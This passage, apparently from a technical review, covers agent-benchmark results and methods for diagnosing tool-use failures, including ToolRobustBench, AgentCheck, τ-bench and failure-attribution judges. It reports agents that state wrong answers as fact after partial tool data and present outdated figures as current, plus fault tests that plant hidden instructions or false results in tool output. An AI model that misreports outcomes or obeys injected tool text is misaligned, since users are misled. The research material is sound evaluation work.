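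The separate losses don't always add up to the combined one. xAI's model did better with all three difficulties than with accents alone. Ray and colleagues suggest that the noise and turn-taking partly compensated for the accents, but chance is another explanation. With 114 tasks per condition, two scores near 35% could easily differ by 6 points or more even if the model's underlying success rate were the same in both conditions.

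### Current scores

The bank is now the hardest text domain. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports that frontier models routinely score above 80% on the three older domains, while GPT-5.5, the best of 11 newer models on the bank, scored 37.4%, with a pass^4 of 20.6%. More recent scores come from outside Sierra. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, publishes bank scores in its *τ³-Banking Benchmark* and telecom scores in its *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*. OpenRouter, which passes requests to companies that host models, publishes airline scores in *τ²-Bench: Airline*.

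| Tasks | Score | Model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 99.1% | JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis, November 2026 |
| Airline | 80.0% | GPT-5.1 | OpenRouter, November 2026 |
| Retail | 81% | GPT-5 | Ray and colleagues, March 2026 |
| Bank | 51.3% | Qwen3.8 Max | Artificial Analysis, late 2026 |
| Voice, realistic | 67% | grok-voice-think-fast-1.0 | Sierra, April 2026 |

The best models score so close to the maximum on telecom that it can no longer separate them, and they fail too rarely for a comparison to explain much. GLM-5.2 shares the top telecom score, although it came last in SafeActBench. Retail and airline probably still have room for higher scores, but how much depends on how many faulty tasks remain. τ³-bench included more than 75 task fixes by the count in EvalScope's *tau3 bench*, many of them from Amazon's audit and contributors such as Anthropic. According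 to *J-tau* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to Japanese, some invalid tasks have survived revision.

The best agents now score higher on the banking tasks when they search for documents themselves than any agent did in March with the documents supplied. The earlier 40% was a limit of the models tested, so a developer would have been wrong to treat it as the most that better search could achieve.

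*τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, September 2026), the newest benchmark in the τ-bench series, tests whether a coding agent can build a whole customer-service agent from a company's records and conversations with a simulated client. Agents built by the best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 23.9% of the test conversations, compared with 82.2% for agents that an expert built with a model's help.

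That benchmark also shows why changing a condition deliberately is useful. Agents scored 0.50 on average when the coding agent that built them had asked the client at least four questions, and 0.16 when it had asked none. But the coding agents chose whether to ask, and the ones that did may have been better in other ways. In a separate telecom experiment, the researchers gave the coding agent a one-line hint about how to structure its design, and the score rose from 31% to 67%. Because the researchers controlled whether the hint was given, it is much more likely to have caused the rise.

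### From an average to a single run

Even a well-controlled comparison explains a difference between averages. Suppose an agent attempts $N$ tasks once alone and once with a customer. It passes $a$ tasks only when alone and $b$ tasks only with the customer. The tasks with the same result in both conditions cancel out, so the difference in its scores is

$$\Delta = \frac{a - b}{N}$$

With 100 tasks, a drop of 18 points could mean that the customer caused 18 failures and prevented none. It could also mean that 30 tasks failed only with her and 12 succeeded only with her, perhaps because her answers supplied a useful clue or because the agent was lucky. The average is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether a particular task failed only with the customer or only without her.

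A developer can narrow this down by repeating one task in both conditions. Suppose an agent repairs the phone in all four runs alone and in none of four runs with the customer. An agent with an even chance of success in both conditions would have only a 1 in 256 chance of producing that result, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The developer would have good reason to blame the conversation, but would not know whether the agent gave a confusing instruction, forgot to ask for a setting or misunderstood the customer's reply.

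Ray and colleagues had to examine 91 failed calls to learn what went wrong. On tasks that text models passed but most voice models failed even in clean conditions, the agent's first critical error was mishearing in 10 of 43 failed calls and faulty reasoning in 13. Across all the failures they examined, the main bottleneck was confirming the caller's identity. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them out, and could then do nothing else. None of the conditions had isolated that step. A narrower experiment could isolate it by starting each call with the caller's identity already confirmed and keeping everything else the same.

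## ToolRobustBench: disturbing one stage of a tool call at a time

An experiment can also isolate a step by testing it alone, with the earlier steps already done correctly. *T-Eval* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2023) does this for tool use. It turns about 550 requests, with solutions that people had checked, into 23,305 short tests of six abilities: planning the calls, reasoning about the next step, picking a tool, working out its arguments, writing the call in the required format, and judging whether a result achieved its purpose. A test from the middle of a solution gives the model the correct earlier steps, so every model faces the same cases, whereas a conditional success rate covers only the runs that reached that step.

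On T-Eval, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had similar overall scores, 86.4 and 84.0, but GPT-4 scored 94.5 at judging results and GPT-3.5 scored 75.6. *ToLeaP* (2025) reports an even larger imbalance within one newer model, Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 93.6 at picking tools and 46.5 at working out arguments. In *TinyLLM*, Haque, Rahman and colleagues (2025) chose BFCL over T-Eval because T-Eval needs a separate template for each model. T-Eval also doesn't deliberately make one stage harder to see which errors follow.

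### Four kinds of disturbance

*ToolRobustBench*, released in August 2026, starts with tasks that models can nearly always do, then disturbs one part of the tool call. It has 40 tools, 16 of which are used in the main experiment. Each is a small local program, such as a unit converter or a calendar, that always returns the same output for the same input.

In one task, a user wants to travel from a hotel to an expo by metro and asks for the route, not just the time. The right function is `calculate_route`. The most similar function, `estimate_travel_time`, takes the same three arguments. The correct result is a route record with a distance of 9 km and a duration of 22 minutes. The third column of the table gives invented examples of how each disturbance might affect this task.

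| What changes | Variants | Possible effect on the route task | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions | Obscure names, vague descriptions, similar neighbours | `calculate_route` appears under an internal code | S1, S2 |
| User's request | Indirect wording, missing details, distractions, contradictions | The user also talks about taking a taxi | S1 to S3 |
| Returned result | Rearranged fields, missing evidence, wrong values, competing answers | The distance is missing | S4 |
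| Runtime feedback | Unavailable service, conflicting attempts, vague errors | The call times out after returning part of the route | S4 |

If the disturbance affects the descriptions or the request, the model writes a call and the scoring code runs it. If it affects the result or the runtime feedback, the model makes the call, receives the altered response and must then give a final answer. When the feedback is disturbed, the model must also determine whether the call succeeded, what went wrong and whether to retry.

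S1 to S5 are the benchmark's own divisions of a tool call. The table sets them beside the stages of the Mill Lane errand.

| ToolRobustBench | Stage of the errand |
|---|---|
| S1: tool selection | Choosing a tool |
| S2: understanding names, descriptions and parameters | Partly choosing a tool, partly filling in the arguments |
| S3: argument binding | Filling in the arguments |
| S4: handling outputs and runtime feedback | Interpreting the result, including error messages |
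| S5: end-to-end success | No single stage, because it is the verdict on the whole task |

ToolRobustBench has no separate division for execution. It supplies the execution errors and tests how the model interprets them. It barely tests whether the model can finish a task, because each task needs only one call.

### From symptom to source

When a task fails, the scoring code first identifies the symptom by asking these questions in order:

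1. Did the model make a call?
2. Does the call have a valid format?
3. Does the name belong to a known tool?
4. Is it the right tool?
5. Are all the required arguments there?
6. Do they have the right values?
7. Did the execution, or the model's judgement after it, produce the expected outcome?

The code, which uses no language model, then compares the symptom with two lists that the researchers wrote for each kind of disturbance. One lists the errors they expect the disturbance to cause directly, and the other lists later errors that may follow from those. If the symptom is on the second list, the code traces it back to the earliest compatible stage and records that stage as the source. If the source is on neither list, the code flags a "boundary violation", which may mean that the disturbance affected a stage it wasn't meant to.

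In an invented request, a user asks whether customer C-204, who has just received invoice 8831, still has an active account. The benchmark has functions called `lookup_customer` and `lookup_invoice`. The disturbance gives them nearly the same description, and the model picks `lookup_invoice` and enters 8831. The answer key lists C-204, so the symptom is a wrong argument. But 8831 is a valid argument for `lookup_invoice`, so the code traces the error back from the arguments to tool selection and records the wrong tool as the source. A developer who relied on the symptom would rewrite the parameter descriptions instead of the function descriptions, which are the ones that need to be clearer.

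*ToolRobustBench* describes the same kind of case, but it's hard to see how it could arise if the checks run strictly in order, because a call to the wrong tool would fail the fourth check before any values were compared. If a call passes that check, the model chose the right tool, and the researchers' lists would be the only basis for tracing a wrong value back to tool selection. This matters because the symptom and the recorded source differed in 35.2% of failures with disturbed descriptions.

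### Returned results cause the most failures

The benchmark combines 48 tasks with 14 variants at three strengths. Adding the undisturbed versions and multiplying by seven models gives 15,456 instances. These are the success rates in percent.

| Model | Undisturbed | Descriptions | Request | Result | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 78.5 | 56.8 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100.0 | 92.6 | 80.9 | 51.2 | 74.8 |
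| GPT-5.4 mini | 98.4 | 85.6 | 78.1 | 50.3 | 70.8 |
| Qwen Plus | 100.0 | 93.1 | 80.2 | 38.0 | 71.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.9 | 90.0 | 74.8 | 48.1 | 63.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 92.7 | 95.8 | 78.3 | 31.9 | 61.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.4 | 88.9 | 70.0 | 42.0 | 64.8 |
| Average | 97.9 | 91.8 | 77.3 | 45.5 | 68.8 |
| Average drop | | 6.1 | 20.6 | 52.4 | 29.1 |

Every model did worst when the returned result was disturbed. GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen Plus have almost the same average over the four disturbances, 71.2% and 70.6%, but Qwen Plus does better with confusing descriptions and GPT-5.4 mini does better with damaged results.

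Disturbing the results lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's success rate by about 43 points, from 75.0% to 31.9%, in the version of the test where it reads a result and then answers. Comparing 31.9% with 92.7%, the model's average over all the undisturbed tests, makes the drop look like about 61 points.

Missing evidence was by far the hardest variant, with 14.2% success. The other three result variants averaged about 56%, still lower than any other kind of disturbance. Stronger disturbances usually reduced success more, but there were exceptions. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 43.1% of the medium runtime tests and 55.6% of the heavy ones. The researchers' explanation is that an explicit failure can be easier to recognise than an ambiguous mixture of old and new data.

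When tool results were disturbed, the scoring code labeled 91.7% of failures "incorrect argument", although the model had already made its call before the result changed. The label presumably refers here to a wrong value in the final answer. Someone who saw only the totals might try to improve how models fill in calls, when most of these errors happened while models were reading results.

The researchers also combined disturbances in five pairs. At medium strength, models succeeded in 44.8% of the combined tests, compared with 62.1% under the more harmful disturbance of each pair alone. At heavy strength, the figures were 20.0% and 29.2%. The researchers conclude that the effects of single disturbances don't predict those of combined ones. But even independent disturbances would do more harm together than alone, because their success rates multiply. A rough calculation from the published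 averages, assuming independence, predicts about 55% success at medium strength and 21% at heavy strength. Independent effects could therefore explain the heavy results, but the medium results suggest some interaction between the disturbances. The most harmful pairs combined competing answers in the result with either similar tools or a contradictory request.

### Repairing the blamed stage

The researchers tested the recorded source of each of 98 failures by correcting the model's output at that stage and checking whether the task then succeeded.

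| Kind of failure | Cases | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| One error and nothing else wrong | 48 | 48 |
| One error with later symptoms | 28 | 23 |
| Several independent errors | 22 | 0 |
| Total | 98 | 71 (72.4%) |

The overall 72.4% makes the attribution look better tested than it is, and it depends on how many failures of each kind were in the sample. The 48 recoveries in the first row follow almost by definition, because correcting the only error in a failure leaves nothing else to go wrong. The second row is the real test, and there the repair worked in 23 of 28 cases. When a failure had several independent errors, repairing one was never enough.

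The repair fixed none of the sampled failures with disturbed runtime feedback, because those tasks need several judgements after the call, which the repair didn't supply. In 63.8% of these failures, the symptom differed from the source. The researchers' explanation is that late feedback can expose earlier mistakes in choosing a tool or filling in arguments. But the scoring code recorded "runtime failure" as the source in 97.6% of cases, so at most 2.4% can trace back to those earlier mistakes.

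Two further experiments changed the model's instructions. GPT-5.4 mini had solved 21 of 30 tasks with disturbed descriptions, and it solved all 30 when the researchers put a clear name next to each obscure name. For disturbed requests, most recorded sources of failure were wrong tool choices, so the researchers predicted that help with arguments wouldn't raise the score. The model solved 21 of 30 tasks both before and after they told it to reason step by step about the arguments. Both results fit the diagnosis, but adding clear names largely undoes the disturbance, and the reasoning instruction might not have helped with arguments in any task. Trying both remedies on both sets of tasks would have been a stronger test.

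### People and models on missing evidence

Models may score low on missing evidence because they are bad at recovering the answer, or because the answer is no longer there. To find out, the researchers had a person judge 60 of the 144 cases. The person found the answer at least partly recoverable in 41 (68.3%). The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded in 27.8% of all 144 cases. The researchers present this as a gap between people and models.

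The two figures use different criteria. The person judged whether the correct answer could be recovered from the damaged result, and the 68.3% includes judgements of "partial". The model had to produce an answer, and a partial one counted as a failure. *ToolRobustBench* doesn't report how many of the 41 judgements were a full "yes", so readers can't tell how much of the 40-point gap would remain if both were scored by the same criterion.

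The judgements suggest that some of the tasks were impossible. At heavy strength, the person found at least a partial answer in only 7 of 20 cases, and the models together solved only one of the 48 heavy cases. An agent that admitted it lacked the information would still have failed. The light cases are better evidence of a weakness in the models, because all 20 in the sample were at least partly recoverable and no model solved more than about half of the 48.

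The researchers expect reading tool results to matter with live services too, but they don't expect the exact percentages to carry over. Their tools are synthetic, and a mistake never spreads from one call to the next. They also planted each disturbance themselves, so they knew where to look, which is rarely possible in a long recorded run. Their lists of expected errors influence which source a failure is attributed to. The recorded source was on the list in 89% to 99% of failures, depending on the disturbance, but the lists themselves may have caused part of that agreement.

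### Replaying a run with one response changed

A developer can run a similar experiment on her own agent. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes a program that records every tool response in a normal run, then reruns the agent with one response changed. The agent gets the recorded responses as long as it makes the same calls. Once its calls differ, the new ones go to the real tools. The developer can then add a fix and repeat the run with the same fault.

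AgentCheck has 120 scenarios, 40 for each of three categories of fault. Execution faults include timeouts and denied permissions. Data faults are outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty results that arrive without an error message. Security faults include hidden instructions in a tool's output.

| Agent | Execution | Data | Security | Total of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 | 29 | 37 | 105 |
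| Gemini 2.5 Flash, zero-shot | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ReAct | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 | 89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 | 38 | 77 |

The agents passed 92% of the execution scenarios but fewer than half of the data scenarios. In one data scenario, the user asks for India's current population, and the tool returns the 2011 census figure, 1.21 billion, labeled with its year. Three agents presented that figure as current. The other two gave a 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion.

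Mazumder and Lia then made the software around Llama retry failed calls. Llama's passes rose from 21 to 40 on the execution scenarios but stayed at 14 on the data scenarios, because retrying can't help when nothing appears to have failed. Retrying worked unusually well on the execution faults because AgentCheck changes only one response, so the second attempt gets the real response. Even passes on refused permissions rose from 3 to 10, though a real server that refuses a request will usually refuse it again.

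Other experiments also found that agents notice error messages more often than bad data. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) planted faults in 24 BFCL conversations and tested six models. The models treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of runs and a plausible wrong value as a problem in 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs with no planted fault, partly because the simulated tools produce errors of their own. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), agents stated a wrong answer as fact in up to 38% of runs when faults returned partial data, but mostly admitted failure when tools refused outright.

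Comparing one normal run with one faulty run can still mislead, because two runs can differ even without a fault. Mazumder and Lia repeated 36 scenarios, got identical verdicts, and conclude that any difference between two runs comes from the fault. But Llama passed 77 scenarios in their main comparison and 72 in the baseline for the retry test, although neither included a fix. Kraishan let the models vary their wording more, and two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery below that rate, to 39.9%.

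An agent may use a false result before it has seen any evidence against it. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) planted false information in 1,191 τ-bench runs. In one scenario, a tool returns confirmation of a flight change without changing the reservation. The agent could discover this by looking up the reservation, but it may do so only after telling the customer that the change went through. In 44 runs, an agent relied on the false information and evidence against it also appeared. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the affected fact in only 17 of these runs. In the other 27, reading results more carefully wouldn't have prevented the first mistake, because the agent hadn't yet seen the evidence, but an earlier check might have.

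### When the interface hides what happened

Sometimes the agent can't find out what happened at all. Suppose it issues a refund, the server processes it and the reply gets lost. The agent sees a timeout, exactly as it would if the refund had never gone through. If it tries again, the customer may get the money twice, and if it doesn't, she may get nothing. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, defines this ambiguity formally. Let $\Gamma(h)$ be what the agent sees after the events $h$, and $A(h)$ the set of safe next actions. Two histories $h$ and $h'$ are ambiguous if

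$$\Gamma(h) = \Gamma(h') \quad\text{and}\quad A(h) \cap A(h') = \varnothing$$

The agent sees the same thing in both cases, and no action is safe in both. A better model might guess correctly more often, but it couldn't be sure. The interface can solve this by letting the agent check whether the refund went through. Or the server can recognise a repeated request as the same refund, which makes a retry safe even if the agent never learns what happened.

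Wang tested such features on Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each comparison kept the task, failure and model the same and changed only the interface.

| What goes wrong | What the better interface offers | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The connection breaks during a call | Resuming the same call | Recovery up 100 |
| The software loses its record of the call | A saved record | Recovery up 100 |
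| The reply gets lost after the action | Protection against repeated actions | Duplicate actions down 56.9 |
| Data or permissions change before the action | Checks before committing | Unsafe changes down 50.0 |
| The tool misreports the outcome | A check of the final state | False final claims down 27.8 |

Showing the agent only the tools it was likely to need also cut the input by about 4,000 tokens without making the agent worse at finding the right tool.

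These effects show that a tool's interface, like the harness, can cause a failure. A benchmark that always attributes failures to the model's own stages would miss this. The effects are large because Wang designed each test around the failure that the feature should fix, so they don't show how much a typical agent would gain.

How much some features help also depends on the model. Checking the final state reduced false claims by 47.9 points for DeepSeek and 35.4 for Qwen, but made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already cautious about claiming success. Resuming calls and keeping a saved record helped all three models equally.

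## Finding the decisive error in a recorded run

Usually a developer has only the trace of a failed run, and nobody has planted a fault in it. Failure attribution means identifying the step that made the run fail, the component responsible (for example, one agent in a team) and the kind of error. Yao and colleagues did this by hand for 40 τ-bench runs, and *ToolRobustBench* does it with fixed rules for single calls. In most of the recent work on large numbers of long runs, a language model reads each trace, and researchers compare its answer with an error that people have marked.

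### First, repaired and decisive errors

Suppose the Mill Lane errand goes like this:

| Step | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up order W1070 | Error: no such order |
| 2 | Looks up order W1007 | The order record, with delivery on 14 May |
| 3 | Calls `modify_user_address` with the new address | The profile address changes |
| 4 | Tells the customer her parcel will reach Mill Lane on 14 May | The run ends and the database check fails |

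The first error, the mistyped order number in step 1, does no harm because the agent corrects it in step 2. Step 3 is the decisive error because the run would have succeeded if the agent had called the right function. The false statement in step 4 results from step 3, and a truthful reply wouldn't have redirected the parcel.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error formally. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if the run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the same run with a correct action in place of the mistake at step $t$. The mistake is decisive if

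$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0$$

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest is the decisive error. The definition also allows later actions to be "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would make a harmless typo in step 1 the decisive error, because the run would succeed if every later action were correct. The definition works only if the later steps change no more than the correction requires.

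Measuring the effect of a correction would take several reruns from the corrected step, because the agent may act differently each time. Human annotators instead read the trace and judge what would have happened if the step had been correct. *Aegis* (2025), a study of 142 failed runs, uses a simpler rule. It labels the first subtask that the agent failed and ignores errors that the agent corrected and that did not affect the outcome.

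### Who&When: three ways to ask a judge

Who&When, a dataset by Zhang, Yin and colleagues, contains 184 failed attempts by teams of agents to answer questions from GAIA and AssistantBench. An algorithm assembled the team for 126 of the runs. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents.

Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. This took them about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per run, partly because they had to visit websites to check whether an agent had missed information or the information wasn't there. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, and discussed those until everyone agreed.

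The researchers then tried three ways of asking a language model to find the error:

- All at once: the model reads the whole trace and names the agent and the step.
- Step by step: the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the trace contains the error, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step remains.

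The table shows how often GPT-4o was right, in percent, when it also had the correct answer to the question.

| Method | Agent, assembled teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, assembled teams | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| All at once | 54.3 | 55.2 | 12.5 | 5.3 |
| Step by step | 35.2 | 34.5 | 25.5 | 7.0 |
| Binary search | 44.1 | 51.7 | 24.0 | 6.9 |

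Reading the whole trace at once helped GPT-4o identify the agent at fault but not the step. When it wasn't given the correct answer to the task, all three methods did worse than chance at finding the step in the assembled teams' runs. The paper's headline figure of 14.2% is the step-by-step method's average over both kinds of team, with and without the answer. Random choice averages 11.6% over the same conditions, so GPT-4o beat chance by only 2.6 percentage points. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which reason before answering, didn't consistently do better.

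These models are now obsolete. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on the 126 runs by assembled teams, using the all-at-once method. GPT-5.5 named the decisive step in 45.2% of the runs. Two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, scored between 45.2% and 50.0% over repeated trials. Switching to one of the other two methods rarely helped.

A random choice of step scored 11.9% in CatchBench, and always naming the first step scores 15.9%. Zhang, Yin and colleagues' random baseline for the same runs was 19.1%, so the baseline depends on the method used to compute it. The newer judges score far above chance but still miss the decisive step in about half of these runs, which average only about nine steps.

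### TRAIL, MAST and AgentErrorBench

Who&When has one label per run. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) labels every error found, whether or not it caused a failure. Its 148 traces contain 841 errors, nearly six per trace. Some traces come from a team of agents answering GAIA questions, and the rest from a single agent fixing bugs in SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. Four people with debugging experience labelled the traces, and the researchers report high agreement on a separate set of 63.

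A judge has to name both the place and the type of each error. The best model tested in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both right for 18.3% of errors on the GAIA traces and 5.0% on the SWE-bench ones. The traces average about 290,000 tokens for GAIA and more than 600,000 for SWE-bench. Three of the eight models couldn't process the SWE-bench set.

Splitting the trace appears to help a great deal. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-5.4 reading whole traces with the same model separately judging each span, which is a single model call or tool call.

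| Share of flagged spans that contain a labelled error | GAIA | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole trace | 29.2% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.4, span by span | 82.3% | 86.0% |

The researchers work at Deepchecks, which developed the span-by-span method, and conclude that the bottleneck is the evaluation method, not the model. That seems broadly right, but the measure favors their method because it ignores the errors a judge misses. On this measure, a judge that flagged every span would score about 29%, because 575 of TRAIL's 1,987 spans contain an error. A whole-trace score of 7% is so far below that that the model may have had some other difficulty, such as copying a span's long identifier correctly out of a huge file.

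TRAIL's labels aren't always consistent either. In one trace that Madvil and colleagues examined, the agent repeatedly called a page-scrolling function with malformed arguments. TRAIL's annotators blamed the tool in steps 4 and 5 and the model in steps 6 and 7, although the model wrote the bad arguments every time. A developer counting errors by component would attribute half of them to the tool.

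MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, is about the kind of failure and not its exact location. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of the field, human experts identified its fourteen types of failure in five agent frameworks attempting 150 tasks. The types fall into three groups:

- Poor design or specification, such as disobeying the task, ignoring an assigned role, repeating steps or losing track of the conversation.
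- Misalignment between agents, such as withholding information, ignoring another agent's input or failing to ask for clarification.
- Poor verification, such as stopping too early or approving a wrong result.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes a later collection of 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, labelled by a language model. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies MAST to its researchers' own agents. Ignoring the task specification was more common (11.8%) than approving a wrong result (9.1%), but verification errors better distinguished failed runs from successful ones. The failure types are useful for describing a system as a whole, but a developer would still have to open a trace to learn which step to change. AgentErrorBench, another dataset from 2025, is closer in size to Who&When, with 200 human-labelled traces.

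### Traverse and the problem of long runs

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on much longer runs. Its benchmark, Traverse, has 1,423 runs in software engineering, computer use and biology. The software and computer-use runs average about 30 steps and can reach 200.

A step counts as a mistake in Traverse if it commits the agent to something, was wrong on the evidence available at the time, and leads away from any path that could still solve the task. A lookup doesn't commit the agent to anything, so the first mistake in the Mill Lane trace would be step 3, not the typo. The agent can still recover from a mistake, as it did in 30.5% of the runs that contained one.

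Two annotators looked for the first mistake independently, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. Kappa was 0.77 for whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 for which step it was. Chance agreement on one step out of 30 is low, so the annotators must have chosen the same step in roughly three quarters of runs or more. The best judges came nowhere near that.

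| Judge | Software engineering | Computer use | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 29.9% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 32.3% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 27.7% | 36.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 24.6% | 39.5% |

The biology runs are easier partly because they average only 10 steps. Only 38 of them failed. Random guessing would find the right step in a few percent of the long runs, so the judges do get some information from the traces. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the mistake in 48.7% of the failed software runs, which might be close enough for a developer who then reads the surrounding steps.

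Judges were also unreliable at detecting whether a run contained a mistake at all. About two in five of the software runs in which GPT-5.5 reported a mistake were actually correct runs. Claude Opus 4.6 missed the mistake in about two thirds of the runs that contained one.

Traverse also shows why counting errors is a poor way to find the decisive one. In software runs, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 45.1% of all mistakes, but only about a third of these were new errors and the rest followed from earlier ones. A developer who started with the most common type of error would therefore often be fixing the result of an earlier mistake. Language models classified the errors as new or inherited, and two of them agreed with a kappa of 0.64.

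### Injected errors

Researchers can avoid doubtful labels by inserting the error themselves, so that they know what caused the failure. Who&When Pro, a much larger successor to Who&When, contains 12,326 traces made this way. However, an inserted error may not resemble one that an agent would make on its own.

Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, provide some evidence on this because they tested the same methods on injected and natural errors. RecordRoute is a small program that doesn't use a language model. It describes each step by the words and short letter sequences it contains, a list of numbers $\phi_i$, and gives the step a score:

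$$\rho_i = w^\top \phi_i$$

To learn the weights $w$, the method compares the labelled step in each training run with every other step in that run and adjusts the weights until the labelled step tends to score higher. In a new run, it picks the step with the highest score.

| | Who&When Pro (injected) | CatchBench (natural) | TraceElephant (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 6,257 | 126 | 218 |
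| Steps per run | 6.1 | 8.7 | 27.1 |
| Always choosing the last step | 29.1% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, without training | 62.3% | 18.3% | 23.9% |
| RecordRoute | 88.5% | 37.5% | 27.1% |

(The Who&When Pro accuracies are averages over eight agent frameworks. If every run counts equally, RecordRoute scores 90.9%.)

RecordRoute had far more training data on Who&When Pro, which could explain part of its drop on natural errors. But Qwen, which had no training on any of the three datasets, also fell from 62.3% to 18.3% on CatchBench runs that are only slightly longer, so training data can't explain its drop.

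The position of the errors suggests that injected errors differ from natural ones. If every run counts equally, 49.4% of injected errors are in the last step, where natural errors hardly ever occur. The wording of injected errors may also make them easier to find. RecordRoute still found 86.8% of them after the researchers had removed the task description and masked the content words, which is surprisingly high for a method without that information. When they tested it on agent frameworks it hadn't been trained on, its accuracy fell to 49.0%, no better than always choosing the last step.

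Zhao and colleagues found a similar problem in faults they had planted for CatchBench. They created one type of fault by changing which earlier step a later step depended on. A simple rule that looked for the broken link detected every case. They made a second set without this marker, but people haven't yet confirmed that its changes are real faults. The researchers therefore don't count results from either set as evidence of how well judges find failures.

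Injected faults are more convincing when they imitate problems outside the agent, such as a slow server, because a planted delay is much like a real one. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted ten types of fault in five multi-agent applications and paired each faulty run with a fault-free run on the same input. The best model identified the type of fault in 24.8% of cases, and no model found the location in more than 31%. Also showing a model the fault-free run helped with some types, raising detection of oversized responses by up to 55 points, but it didn't help when a safety check had wrongly let a request through.

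### Does locating errors improve agents?

Rahman and colleagues used their labels to train Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters. Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the frontier models did. They had Scout choose among several attempts at the same task.

| Benchmark | Attempts per task | Success of a single attempt | Success of Scout's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 5 | 81.8% | 90.2% |
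| SWE-bench Verified | About 3 | 75.6% | 78.0% |
| BixBench | 16 | 50.1% | 53.2% |

Scout also chose better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reached 84.3% on Terminal-Bench and 75.8% on SWE-bench. The Terminal-Bench gain amounts to only seven or eight more tasks solved out of 89.

These gains come from choosing the attempt that Scout estimates is most likely to be correct, not from repairing the located step. The agent is never told where it went wrong. Training on located errors evidently made Scout good at judging whole runs, which is useful but isn't the benefit that the paper's title suggests. A direct test would return the agent to the step that Scout identified as the error, correct that step, and compare the result with correcting some other step.

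Like pass@k, this kind of selection suits code better than customer service, unless the company first runs all the agent's attempts on a copy of the database.

### State tracking in the airline tasks

Another approach is to look for errors that are more common in failed runs than in successful ones. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Features to Actions*, using one o4-mini run of each of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. GPT-5 checked the traces for six kinds of problem without being shown the results. One was inconsistent state tracking, in which the agent's picture of the situation no longer matches the records, for example because it has mixed up two reservations.

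GPT-5 found this problem in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones, so it was 2.7 times as common in failures. The percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent state tracking | 10 | 6 |
| No such problem | 9 | 25 |

(The paper reports 22 failures and 28 successes elsewhere, and doesn't explain the discrepancy.) The success rate was 37.5% with the tracking problem and 73.5% without it. The abstract calls this a 49% reduction in the probability of success, which suggests that the problem caused the failures.

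The same pattern could appear even if losing track caused none of the failures. Suppose 20 of the 50 tasks are hard and 30 are easy, and the agent fails 14 of the hard tasks and 5 of the easy ones. It loses track in 60% of the hard tasks and 10% of the easy ones, whether or not it fails. On average, about 9 of the 19 failed runs and 6 of the 31 successful ones would then contain a tracking problem. That is almost exactly what the researchers found, but in this example better tracking would not have prevented any of the failures.

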